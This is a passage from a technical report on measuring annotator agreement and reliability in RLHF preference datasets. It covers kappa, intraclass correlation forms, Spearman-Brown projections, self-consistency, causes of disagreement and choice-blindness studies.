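| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | HH-RLHF pairs, ties allowed | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| 2026 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% | 0.118 (alpha) |
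| 2026 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Dementia-care dialogue | – | 0.52 (Fleiss); 0.59 (alpha) |
| 2026 | *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Images | 83.8%, ties left out | 0.49 (Fleiss, with ties) |

Nearly every figure for unfiltered data is below 0.6. The exception is harmlessness in *RMB*, whose converted figure is doubtful if the labels were skewed. Almost every unfiltered dataset here would fail Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. There is no sign that agreement has improved since 2019, although tasks and scales have changed so much that a trend would be hard to see.

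The order of the rows is weak evidence of which annotators were better. In the InstructGPT project, the separate group who had not gone through the screening test agreed with each other more than the screened annotators did. MultiPref's score of 0.268 is much lower than HelpSteer3-Preference's, but its design would lower any group's score. *ResponseRank* reports that each pair went to two people with graduate degrees in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227. Of their answers, 26% were ties, and nobody had removed the outliers.

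Comparing kappas is misleading even within HelpSteer3-Preference. The multilingual subset has the lowest kappa, at 0.857 against 0.896 for general prompts, but its annotators apparently disagreed with each other no more than those labelling general prompts did. They gave fewer strong preferences, so the same amount of disagreement lowered kappa more. When two annotators use a scale in the same way, weighted kappa is one minus their average squared difference divided by twice the variance of the labels. The published standard deviations are 1.70 for the multilingual subset and 2.04 for the general one, which gives an average squared difference between 0.8 and 0.9 in both.

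Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3-Preference's overall kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only the newer figure includes pairs that averaged to a tie. With those pairs included, the older dataset's kappa is 0.843, so the increase is about four times as large as the published table suggests.

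## The intraclass correlation for preference ratings

Like weighted kappa, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical ratings and depends on how spread out they are. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from the pairs rather than the annotators. Calculating it requires estimating these two variances separately, and the estimates are often more useful than the ICC itself.

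### Pairs, annotators and the residual

Suppose annotators rate each pair from −3 (the left response is much better) to 3 (the right response is much better). The standard model treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + pair effect + annotator effect + residual

The pair effect is the difference between the average rating a pair would get from all possible annotators and the overall mean. The annotator effect is a constant that one person adds to every rating. The residual is everything else. If the three are uncorrelated, the variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances, P, A and E. For example, if P is 1.0, A is 0.1 and E is 1.5, the total is 2.6.

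To estimate these from data, one uses an analysis of variance, which produces a "mean square" for each source. With n pairs and k annotators who all rate every pair, the expected mean squares are:

- pairs: MSP = E + kP
- annotators: MSA = E + nA
- residual: MSE = E

For 100 pairs and three annotators, these are 4.5, 11.5 and 1.5. Solving for the variances gives P = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1.0 and A = (11.5 − 1.5)/100 = 0.1. Mean squares computed from real data vary by chance, so an estimated variance can be negative.

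The residual mixes an annotator's settled opinion of a particular pair with momentary noise. Separating the two requires annotators to rate the same pair more than once. Annotators can be fairly consistent with themselves and still agree poorly with each other. For example, if settled opinion accounts for 0.9 of the residual variance of 1.5, one annotator's two ratings of the same pair correlate at (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.9)/2.6 = 0.77, while two different annotators' ratings correlate at 0.38.

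### Six versions in two notations

Three choices determine which ICC to use.

The first choice is between a one-way and a two-way model. In a one-way design every pair has its own set of annotators, so nobody can tell an unusual pair from an unusual annotator, and the annotator variance, A, and the residual variance, E, merge into a single within-pair variance, W. In a two-way design the same annotators rate many pairs, so A can be estimated separately.

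The intraclass correlation can measure either absolute agreement or consistency. If one annotator's ratings are always half a point above another's, the absolute-agreement version counts that difference as error and the consistency version does not.

The third choice, between the reliability of one annotator and that of the mean of k annotators, depends on which labels the developer will train on. If three people label each overlap pair but only one person labels each remaining pair, the single-annotator version applies to most of the batch.

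*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) defines six forms of the coefficient and labels each with two symbols, the first for the design and the second for the number of ratings averaged. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) uses A for agreement and C for consistency.

| Model and definition | Ratings used | 1979 notation | 1996 notation | Formula | Example (k = 3) |
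|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | One | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | P / (P + W) | 0.38 |
| One-way | Mean of k | ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | P / (P + W/k) | 0.65 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | One | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | P / (P + A + E) | 0.38 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | Mean of k | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | P / (P + (A + E)/k) | 0.65 |
| Two-way, consistency | One | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | P / (P + E) | 0.40 |
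| Two-way, consistency | Mean of k | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | P / (P + E/k) | 0.67 |

Software usually works from the mean squares directly. For a single annotator and absolute agreement, the formula is:

ICC(A,1) = (MSP − MSE) / (MSP + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSA − MSE))

With the mean squares above, this is 3.0/7.8, or 0.38 again. Dropping the last term of the denominator gives ICC(C,1).

The 1979 notation ties the definition to whether the annotators are a sample from a larger pool ("random", as in ICC(2,1)) or the only ones of interest ("fixed", as in ICC(3,1)). McGraw and Wong's system has ten forms because it allows either definition with either kind of annotator. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, point out that the random and fixed versions of the same definition use the same formula, so the distinction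 affects only how far the result generalises. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that annotators should rarely if ever count as fixed, even when a team changes slowly. A vendor's workforce is a sample, since next month's labels will come partly from other people.

### When annotators overlap only partly

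Commercial overlap sets, where many annotators each label a few pairs, usually fall between the two designs. Ten Hove and colleagues adapt the formulas to this case in two ways.

They replace k with the harmonic mean of the number of annotators per pair. If 20% of pairs have four labels each and the rest have one, the ordinary mean is 1.6 labels per pair but the harmonic mean is 1.18. In the example, averaging the labels on pairs that have several would raise the reliability of the whole set from 0.38 to just 0.42.

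They also add part of A back into the error for consistency, because the ratings of two pairs can differ simply because different annotators gave them. When k annotators are drawn at random for each pair from a pool of N, the fraction of A added back is approximately 1/k − 1/N. With three annotators from a pool of 200, this is 0.33, almost the full 1/3 that absolute agreement would count. So for a large workforce, the choice between consistency and agreement makes almost no difference.

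Buyers who want to estimate each annotator's average rating equally well need a more regular assignment. Fleiss (1981) recommends balanced incomplete blocks, in which every pair of annotators shares the same number of items. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a similar rotation in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, with three of four people rating each of 60 AI-written interpretations of interview excerpts. They gave the rotation as their reason for reporting ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k), although these forms assume that the same people rate every item. The mistake probably had little effect, because with three of the four raters on each item, only about a twelfth of A belongs in the error for the mean.

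### The Spearman-Brown formula

The reliability of a mean follows from the reliability of one rating. Write r for the single-annotator ICC and W for all the annotator-related variance. Since r = P/(P + W), the ratio W/P equals (1 − r)/r. Averaging k independent ratings leaves P alone and divides W by k:

reliability of the mean = P / (P + W/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For Han and colleagues, single-rater values of 0.492 and 0.545 become 0.744 and 0.782 for the mean of three, exactly as published. One can also solve the formula for the number of annotators needed to reach a target reliability R:

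k = (R / (1 − R)) × ((1 − r) / r)

In the example, the second factor is 1.6, so a target of 0.7 needs four annotators per pair (3.7 before rounding up), 0.8 needs seven and 0.9 needs fifteen.

The formula assumes that new annotators resemble the existing ones and make independent errors. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all annotators share, and the analysis counts them as part of P. Discussion between annotators also breaks the assumption of independence. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that once raters have discussed their ratings, those ratings no longer measure the reliability of independent raters.

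Quadratic-weighted kappa is close to a single-annotator ICC for absolute agreement, so the formula can be applied to the raw kappa of 0.489 in HelpSteer2-Preference. It gives a reliability of about 0.74 for the mean of three unfiltered labels, which is a more useful figure than the filtered kappas.

The formula can also be run in reverse to estimate the reliability of a single rater, which makes panels of different sizes comparable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models score items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the human panel had a reliability of 0.881 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the AI panel had 0.820. But the human panel had twice as many raters, and averaging more raters raises reliability. The single-rater values are 0.38 for a person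 and 0.43 for a model, so the models are more reliable individually. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a single person is still more reliable than a single model, at 0.43 against 0.22.

Reliability also limits the measured performance of even a perfect reward model. The highest possible correlation between ratings and their true values is the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the example, a model whose margins tracked the pair effects perfectly would correlate at 0.62 with single ratings and at 0.81 with means of three ratings.

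### The same annotators on closer pairs

Closer pairs lower the ICC, like any measure of reliability, even when annotators are just as careful. If the variance between pairs in the example falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while A and E stay at 0.1 and 1.5, the single-annotator ICC is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 1.5) = 0.24

The mean of three drops from 0.65 to 0.48, and a reliability of 0.8 would take thirteen annotators per pair instead of seven.

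Li and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they compared average human scores with average AI scores on the 0-to-5 scale. On STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are, the human and AI averages differed by 10.2% of the scale and the ICC was 0.905. On MT-Bench the averages were closer, differing by 8.5%, but the ICC was much lower, at 0.517. The ICC was probably lower because most of the MT-Bench answers deserved fairly similar scores, while the STS-B sentence pairs range from unrelated to identical.

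Mixing different kinds of material raises the ICC. The ICC between people and AI models was 0.853 when pooled over all six benchmarks, although three of the six had values below 0.6. Pooling counts differences between benchmarks as differences between items, and raters can easily tell that a toxic sentence should score differently from a decent summary. A vendor could raise a batch's ICC in the same way by adding pairs with one obviously bad response.

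ICCs from batches with different material are therefore not directly comparable. It is better to compare the error variance, which is the total variance multiplied by one minus the single-annotator ICC for absolute agreement. In the example, this is 2.6 × 0.615 = 1.6 for the first batch and 2.1 × 0.762 = 1.6 for the second. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend publishing every variance component so that readers can work out the ICC that fits their own use.

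Error variance can also depend on which pairs are rated. If the scale ends at 3, annotators who all think a response is far better cannot rate it any higher than that, so very clear pairs tend to have small residuals. Using anchor pairs avoids this problem.

### Signed strengths and the order of the responses

Like kappa, the ICC depends on whether an analyst codes the ratings by position or by model. Suppose the pairs compare a new model with an old one, and annotators favour the new one by one point on average. If the analyst codes by model, the ratings have a mean of 1 and the example's variances, so the single-annotator ICC is 0.38. If the analyst codes by position and the order is randomised, the mean becomes zero and the general preference for the new model turns into differences between pairs. This raises P to 1.0 + 1² = 2.0 and the ICC to 2.0/3.6 = 0.56. The higher figure seems more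 relevant to reward model training, since a reward model has to learn both that the new model's responses are usually better and when they are better by more than usual.

Position coding also changes what the annotator effect means. With the order randomised, an annotator's average rating should be close to zero, so A mostly measures how much annotators differ in favouring one side of the screen, and it is often small. If an annotator uses 3 and −3 where others use 1 and −1, the high and low ratings cancel out in the average, so the difference goes into the residual rather than A. This lowers the ICC, just as it lowers weighted kappa.

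The ICC also depends on whether all annotators see the responses in a pair in the same order. Suppose every annotator leans half a point towards the right-hand response. If they all see the same order and an analyst codes the ratings by model, this bias raises the ratings of some pairs and lowers those of others for every annotator. The shifts look like real differences between pairs, so they add 0.25 to P and raise the ICC from 0.38 to 0.44. If the order is randomised separately for each annotator, the same bias adds to the residual instead, and the ICC falls from 0.38 to 0.35. Separate randomisation is safer because a shared bias then lowers the ICC rather than inflating it.

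When annotators rate responses individually, as with HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, some are stricter than others. Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels this strictness only if the same person scored both. When different people score them, the ICC should be the absolute-agreement form.

### Two-way choices

Many annotators only choose a response and don't rate how strongly they prefer it. One can code these choices as 0 and 1 and run the same analysis of variance, and with randomised positions the result is close to kappa or alpha. But the model fits badly because it assumes the same residual variance for every pair, while the variance of a binary choice depends on its probability, ranging from zero when everybody agrees to 0.25 when people split evenly.

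A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding up the effects on the scale of log-odds:

ln(P(right) / P(left)) = overall lean + pair effect + annotator effect

The pair effect plays the same role here as the reward margin in the Bradley-Terry model. There is no residual term, because the randomness is in the choice itself. The ICC therefore uses the variance of the standard logistic distribution, π²/3 (about 3.29), in place of E.

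An ICC on this kind of underlying scale is higher than the kappa for the same choices. If ratings follow a normal distribution centred on zero and annotators choose according to the sign of their rating, then:

kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(ICC)

The annotators in the example, whose strength ratings have an ICC of 0.38, would agree on 63% of choices and have a kappa of 0.25. Those are almost exactly the figures for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The same people can therefore have a higher ICC for strength than kappa for choices, even when they do both tasks equally carefully.

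### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) reports the reliability of single choices and of averages separately. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the other from an older or non-reasoning counterpart. The readers picked a story for each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then one overall.

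Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Averaged over the five qualities, the ICC for a single reader, ICC(C,1), was 0.08, and the ICC for the mean of all seven readers was 0.33. A seven-reader ICC of 0.33 means that if another seven similar readers judged the same stories, the two groups' vote shares would correlate at about 0.33. The seven-reader ICC varied widely by quality; it was 0.62 for empathy but 0.12 for narrative complexity. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 17 readers for empathy and about 200 for narrative complexity.

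The researchers compared these figures with a 2024 study that used the same five qualities, in which the average of five raters had an ICC of 0.60. They projected their own results to five readers and got 0.27. (They projected each quality separately and then averaged the results. Projecting the average of 0.08 would give 0.30.) They attribute the drop mainly to the material, since quality varied more in the 2024 study, which included stories by people and by much weaker models.

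That explanation is plausible, but the comparison also mixes two kinds of rating. The 2024 raters scored each story from 1 to 5, while the seven readers made two-way choices, a format that lowers the coefficient by itself. Under the normality assumption above, 0.08 for choices corresponds to about 0.13 on an underlying scale. The single-rater coefficient for 2024 was 0.24, so the difference in format could account for roughly a third of the gap.

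Alpha in the study also depended on how choices were coded. It averaged 0.070 when they were coded by position and 0.048 when they were coded by whether the reader chose the reasoning model. The same change in coding lowered alpha from 0.082 to −0.006 for how strongly a story provoked emotion, where readers chose the reasoning model 61% to 71% of the time.

For other analyses, the researchers fitted 18 logistic mixed models, one for each combination of three model pairings and six questions, with choices coded by model. The median variance was 0.38 between readers and 0.28 between pairs, and the variance between readers was larger in 12 of the 18 fits. Putting these medians into the formula gives an ICC of about 0.07. Under this coding, the annotator effect is a reader's general liking for the reasoning models' stories, which one reader preferred 80% of the time and another 37%. If choices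 were coded by position instead, most of that difference would move into the residual. The individual variance estimates are very rough because each fit used only 20 pairs and seven readers, and the variance between pairs was estimated as exactly zero in six fits.

### Cut-offs for the ICC

Two scales for interpreting the intraclass correlation are in common use. In 1994 the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti proposed calling values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Koo and Li use stricter cutoffs, calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. The reliability of 0.65 for the mean of three in the example is good on Cicchetti's scale and moderate on Koo and Li's.

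Koo and Li attach conditions to their cutoffs that people often leave out when quoting them. They write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and that a low ICC can come from a lack of variety in the rated items. Their labels are for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters, and they apply them to the 95% confidence interval, not to the estimate. This matters considerably for small overlap sets. With 50 pairs and three annotators, an estimated ICC(C,1) of 0.40 has an interval from about 0.23 to 0.57, which is "poor" to "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale and "poor" to "fair" on Cicchetti's.

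The larger problem is that the reliability category depends on more than the annotators. By Cicchetti's standard, a single rating in the example is "poor" (0.38), while the mean of seven ratings by the same kind of annotator is "excellent" (0.81). Halving the variance between pairs lowers the reliability of the mean of three ratings from "good" to "fair", even if the annotators work exactly as before. Koo and Li's advice to use varied items is sensible for testing a clinical instrument, but a buyer of preference labels needs to know how reliable they are on the pairs in the batch, which may all be close.

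Like the usual cut-offs for kappa, neither scale accounts for how label errors affect a trained reward model, so neither is a good basis for accepting or rejecting a batch. A contract that specifies a minimum ICC should at least state the ICC version, the number of annotators whose ratings are averaged and the anchor pairs used to measure it.

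## Disagreement that is not error

Repeated labels can separate the settled opinions in the intraclass correlation's residual from momentary slips, and so help to explain why annotators disagree.

### Agreement between annotators and consistency within them

Suppose annotators act on whatever leaning they have 95% of the time. Four different situations then give these rates of matching labels:

| Situation | One annotator, same pair twice | Two annotators, same pair |
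|---|---|---|
| Shared, stable judgement: everyone leans towards the better response | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Stable differences of taste: 60% lean towards one response, 40% towards the other | 90.5% | 51.6% |
| No preference: everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Shared bias: everyone leans towards the longer response | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Intra-annotator consistency easily distinguishes people with strong opposing tastes from people with no opinion, whereas inter-rater agreement barely does. Neither measure detects a bias that the annotators share. Detecting one requires gold pairs whose answers were set by experts without that bias.

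The table has no row for high agreement between annotators and low consistency within each annotator's own choices. Annotators who can't reproduce their own choices can't reliably match their colleagues' either, so this combination arises only if everyone changes their standard together between sessions, which would be drift.

Real batches mix these situations, and a subtraction gives a rough idea of the proportions. For a given pair, let p and q be the probabilities that two annotators choose the left-hand response. They contradict each other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If each sees the pair twice, they contradict themselves with probabilities 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Taking the average of these two away from the first expression leaves (p − q)², so across a batch:

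disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = average of (p − q)²

If annotators contradict each other on 27% of pairs, and contradict themselves on 15% when they label the same pair again, stable differences between annotators account for 12 of the 27 percentage points and unstable choices for the other 15. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, so this calculation will overestimate the share due to stable differences.

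Annotators who consistently disagree may be interpreting the instructions differently rather than expressing different tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (a position paper also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each will repeat their own choices if asked again. Clearer instructions could remove this disagreement without changing anyone's taste, but interviewing the annotators may be the only way to distinguish it from a difference in taste.

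### How often people repeat themselves

Few projects ask annotators to label the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed natural language processing research in *Consistency is Key* and found that it rarely reports intra-annotator agreement. For preferences between AI responses, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides one of the few available figures, 68% agreement from ten participants.

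Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and issues, the correlation between answers was close to zero. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the respondent had no opinion but gave an answer anyway.

Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert, who had also written the labelling scheme, did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the repeats was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, a repeat often started the same function one step earlier or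 later, so the changes weren't simply random. The study covers only one person, and the task is far from preference labelling, but it shows that someone can be more consistent on one question than on another about the same text.

Labels from three families of AI models agreed across repeated runs with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets suggests that unusually stable "human" labels may therefore be a sign that an annotator used a model. But a single human reader is too little evidence for a rule, especially since the models' runs were almost simultaneous and the human's were months apart.

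In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues use self-consistency to separate poor work from sincere differences of opinion. This is the right approach for subjective tasks, because comparing annotators with the majority would penalise a careful person with unusual taste. But measuring one person's consistency takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For someone who repeats 80% of their choices, 20 repeats give a 95% interval from about 62% to 98%, which is narrow enough to identify people who choose at random but not to rank the others.

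### What divides annotators

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of why people disagree about AI responses. Zhang and colleagues analysed the individual labels for about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

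Those rates alone don't show that annotators have different tastes. If four people each pick the right response 84% of the time, with independent errors, at least one will dissent on half of all pairs.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from reading 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, which they used to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. The percentages for these causes add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

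| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
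| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that over 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or how annotators read an ambiguous prompt.

This is plausible, but the method can't establish it. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length, and the table doesn't compare the disputed pairs with pairs on which everyone agreed. The table also has no row for mistakes by tired annotators, since its last row covers mistakes in the responses. An annotator's mistake would probably be counted under whichever difference between the responses was most visible. The three researchers who tested the list agreed only moderately about the causes, with alphas of 0.68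 and 0.62.

Following the same annotators across many items gives better evidence of stable differences. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, and the researchers attribute most of this variation to who was on the team rather than to the batches' content. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates item difficulty from annotators' tendencies. In its case study, certain annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, which random slips would not produce. Neither task involved choosing between AI responses, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to preference labels.

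### How reward models score divisive pairs

Ideally, a reward model would be less confident about pairs that split annotators, whatever the cause of the split. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 language model, and tested them on held-out pairs. With majority labels from MultiPref, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.786 on pairs where annotators had agreed and 0.798 where they had diverged. Training on every individual label reduced these to 0.669 and 0.663. The model became less confident overall but no better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators. With majority labels from HelpSteer2, the results were slightly better, at 0.751 for agreed pairs and 0.722 for diverging ones.

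Training a reward model on all the labels should produce small margins for pairs with split votes, but the model also has to score new pairs that no one has labelled. If one response is long and thorough and the other is short and direct, a model that has learned that most people like thoroughness will give them very different scores, even if a large minority would strongly prefer the short one.

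Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. The difference between two scores then has a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and more than 1.5 a significant one. Suppose response A scores 1.0 higher than response B on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about one annotator in a thousand will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 23% will prefer B, 12% slightly and 11% significantly.

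To test this, they measured how often a model ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. The model with variances scored 62% and 58%, and was no less accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores reached 65%, but that still means it got the order wrong more than a third of the time. The predicted variance also doesn't show why people disagree, because a pair that confuses everyone and a pair that divides annotators into two firm camps can both have a wide spread.

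AI judges had the same difficulty. One declared a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

### Different scores for the same item

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express a preference. They searched two datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored AI responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators used a similar scale to score how harmful prompts were.

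Neither project had planned a systematic retest, so the researchers looked for near-repeats. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical embeddings have a similarity of 1). They counted an inconsistency when the same annotator's scores for two matched items differed by at least 15 points.

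By this measure, 19.9% of matched pairs (136 pairs) and 26.6% of annotators in PRISM were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 91% of annotators had at least one inconsistency. However, a robustness check in the same paper gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 matched pairs, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 19.9%.

Both rates are hard to interpret because identical prompts can have different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other cases, the annotator may have given different scores because one response was better. This may also explain the higher rate, since PRISM participants rate several models' answers to the same prompt.

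The 15-point threshold is also easy to exceed. The researchers chose it partly because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired ratings. If these differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 32% will exceed one standard deviation. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of the 673 comparisons did.

The clearest cases are the 44 in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by an average of 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

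The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

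The proportions depend heavily on judgement and on which items recurred. A greeting is much more likely than a long explanation to appear twice word for word, and 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks or similar exchanges. The researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes, but their criteria included content that nobody could plausibly have a preference about. They also kept only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, which excludes repeats where people gave the same score, so the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are.

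**Differences in wording.** PluriHarms had seven matched pairs of prompts but no identical prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and 16.7% of ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

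A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed with those decisions, since they rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful on average. The two prompts about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence. Their average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these results, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining annotators rated unambiguous items sensibly. They add that inattention wouldn't explain why greetings produced non-attitudes in PRISM while contested topics produced constructed preferences.

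The PRISM argument is weak because the coding criteria partly built in that pattern. The PluriHarms argument is better: gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 22% to 24% of ratings for the two technical pairs, but only 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. Careless annotators should make mistakes on easy items too. Still, passing an attention check doesn't mean someone read every later item carefully, and a hurried reader is more likely to misjudge a technical item about boron control than a question about where a chief executive went to college.

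### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

The gap may not show that unstable answers lean towards leniency, because nobody rated anything twice. The researchers instead sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured consistency by how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who scores mild animal cruelty lower than graphic animal cruelty therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives both 100. Strict annotators may look consistent because many of their ratings are near the top of the scale.

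The finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority verdicts is also doubtful. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. In the appendix, they report 17 flips when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The sum, 28, is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the published percentage probably combines the two counts. If so, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. It is unknown whether those changes were improvements, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

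Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in this measure, so a buyer probably can't avoid inconsistent annotators by screening for them.

### Choices that people didn't notice had changed

A more dramatic challenge to preference labels is choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has replaced what they chose. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half the choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain why. For four of these ten choices, the page showed the response they had rejected.

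Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the response they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

The original choices may still have been meaningful. Participants saw both responses when they chose, but only one when they explained the choice, and the page told them it was the one they had chosen. A person could choose A every time they saw the pair and still go along with B when it was presented as their choice, out of poor memory, trust in the website or a wish to finish.

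The explanations support this reading to some extent. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), people justified their choice with details from the response they had originally chosen, without mentioning the swap. In 42 cases they used details from the substitute, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. Nine participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task. (AI models classified the explanations, with people checking some of the results.)

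Testing whether the original labels were reliable would require showing people pairs they had already labelled, with both responses visible and no swap. Wu leaves this to future work. The retest should exclude pairs that were swapped the first time, because earlier experiments found that people's later choices move towards the option they wrongly believe they chose.

More worryingly, participants in the study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and the existing labels are right 69% to 76% of the time, as the agreement data suggested, the participants were right on about 62% to 66% of pairs.

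The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to find labels that software has recorded in reverse. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but this tested how much harm wrong labels do, not whether these annotators' labels were wrong.

### Information or noise?

Some argue for preserving disagreement because it shows what different users want. If 40% of annotators reliably prefer shorter answers, a majority label erases that preference, and the reward model may be as confident as if everyone had agreed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) adds that modelling individual annotators can improve what a model learns while preserving legitimate differences.

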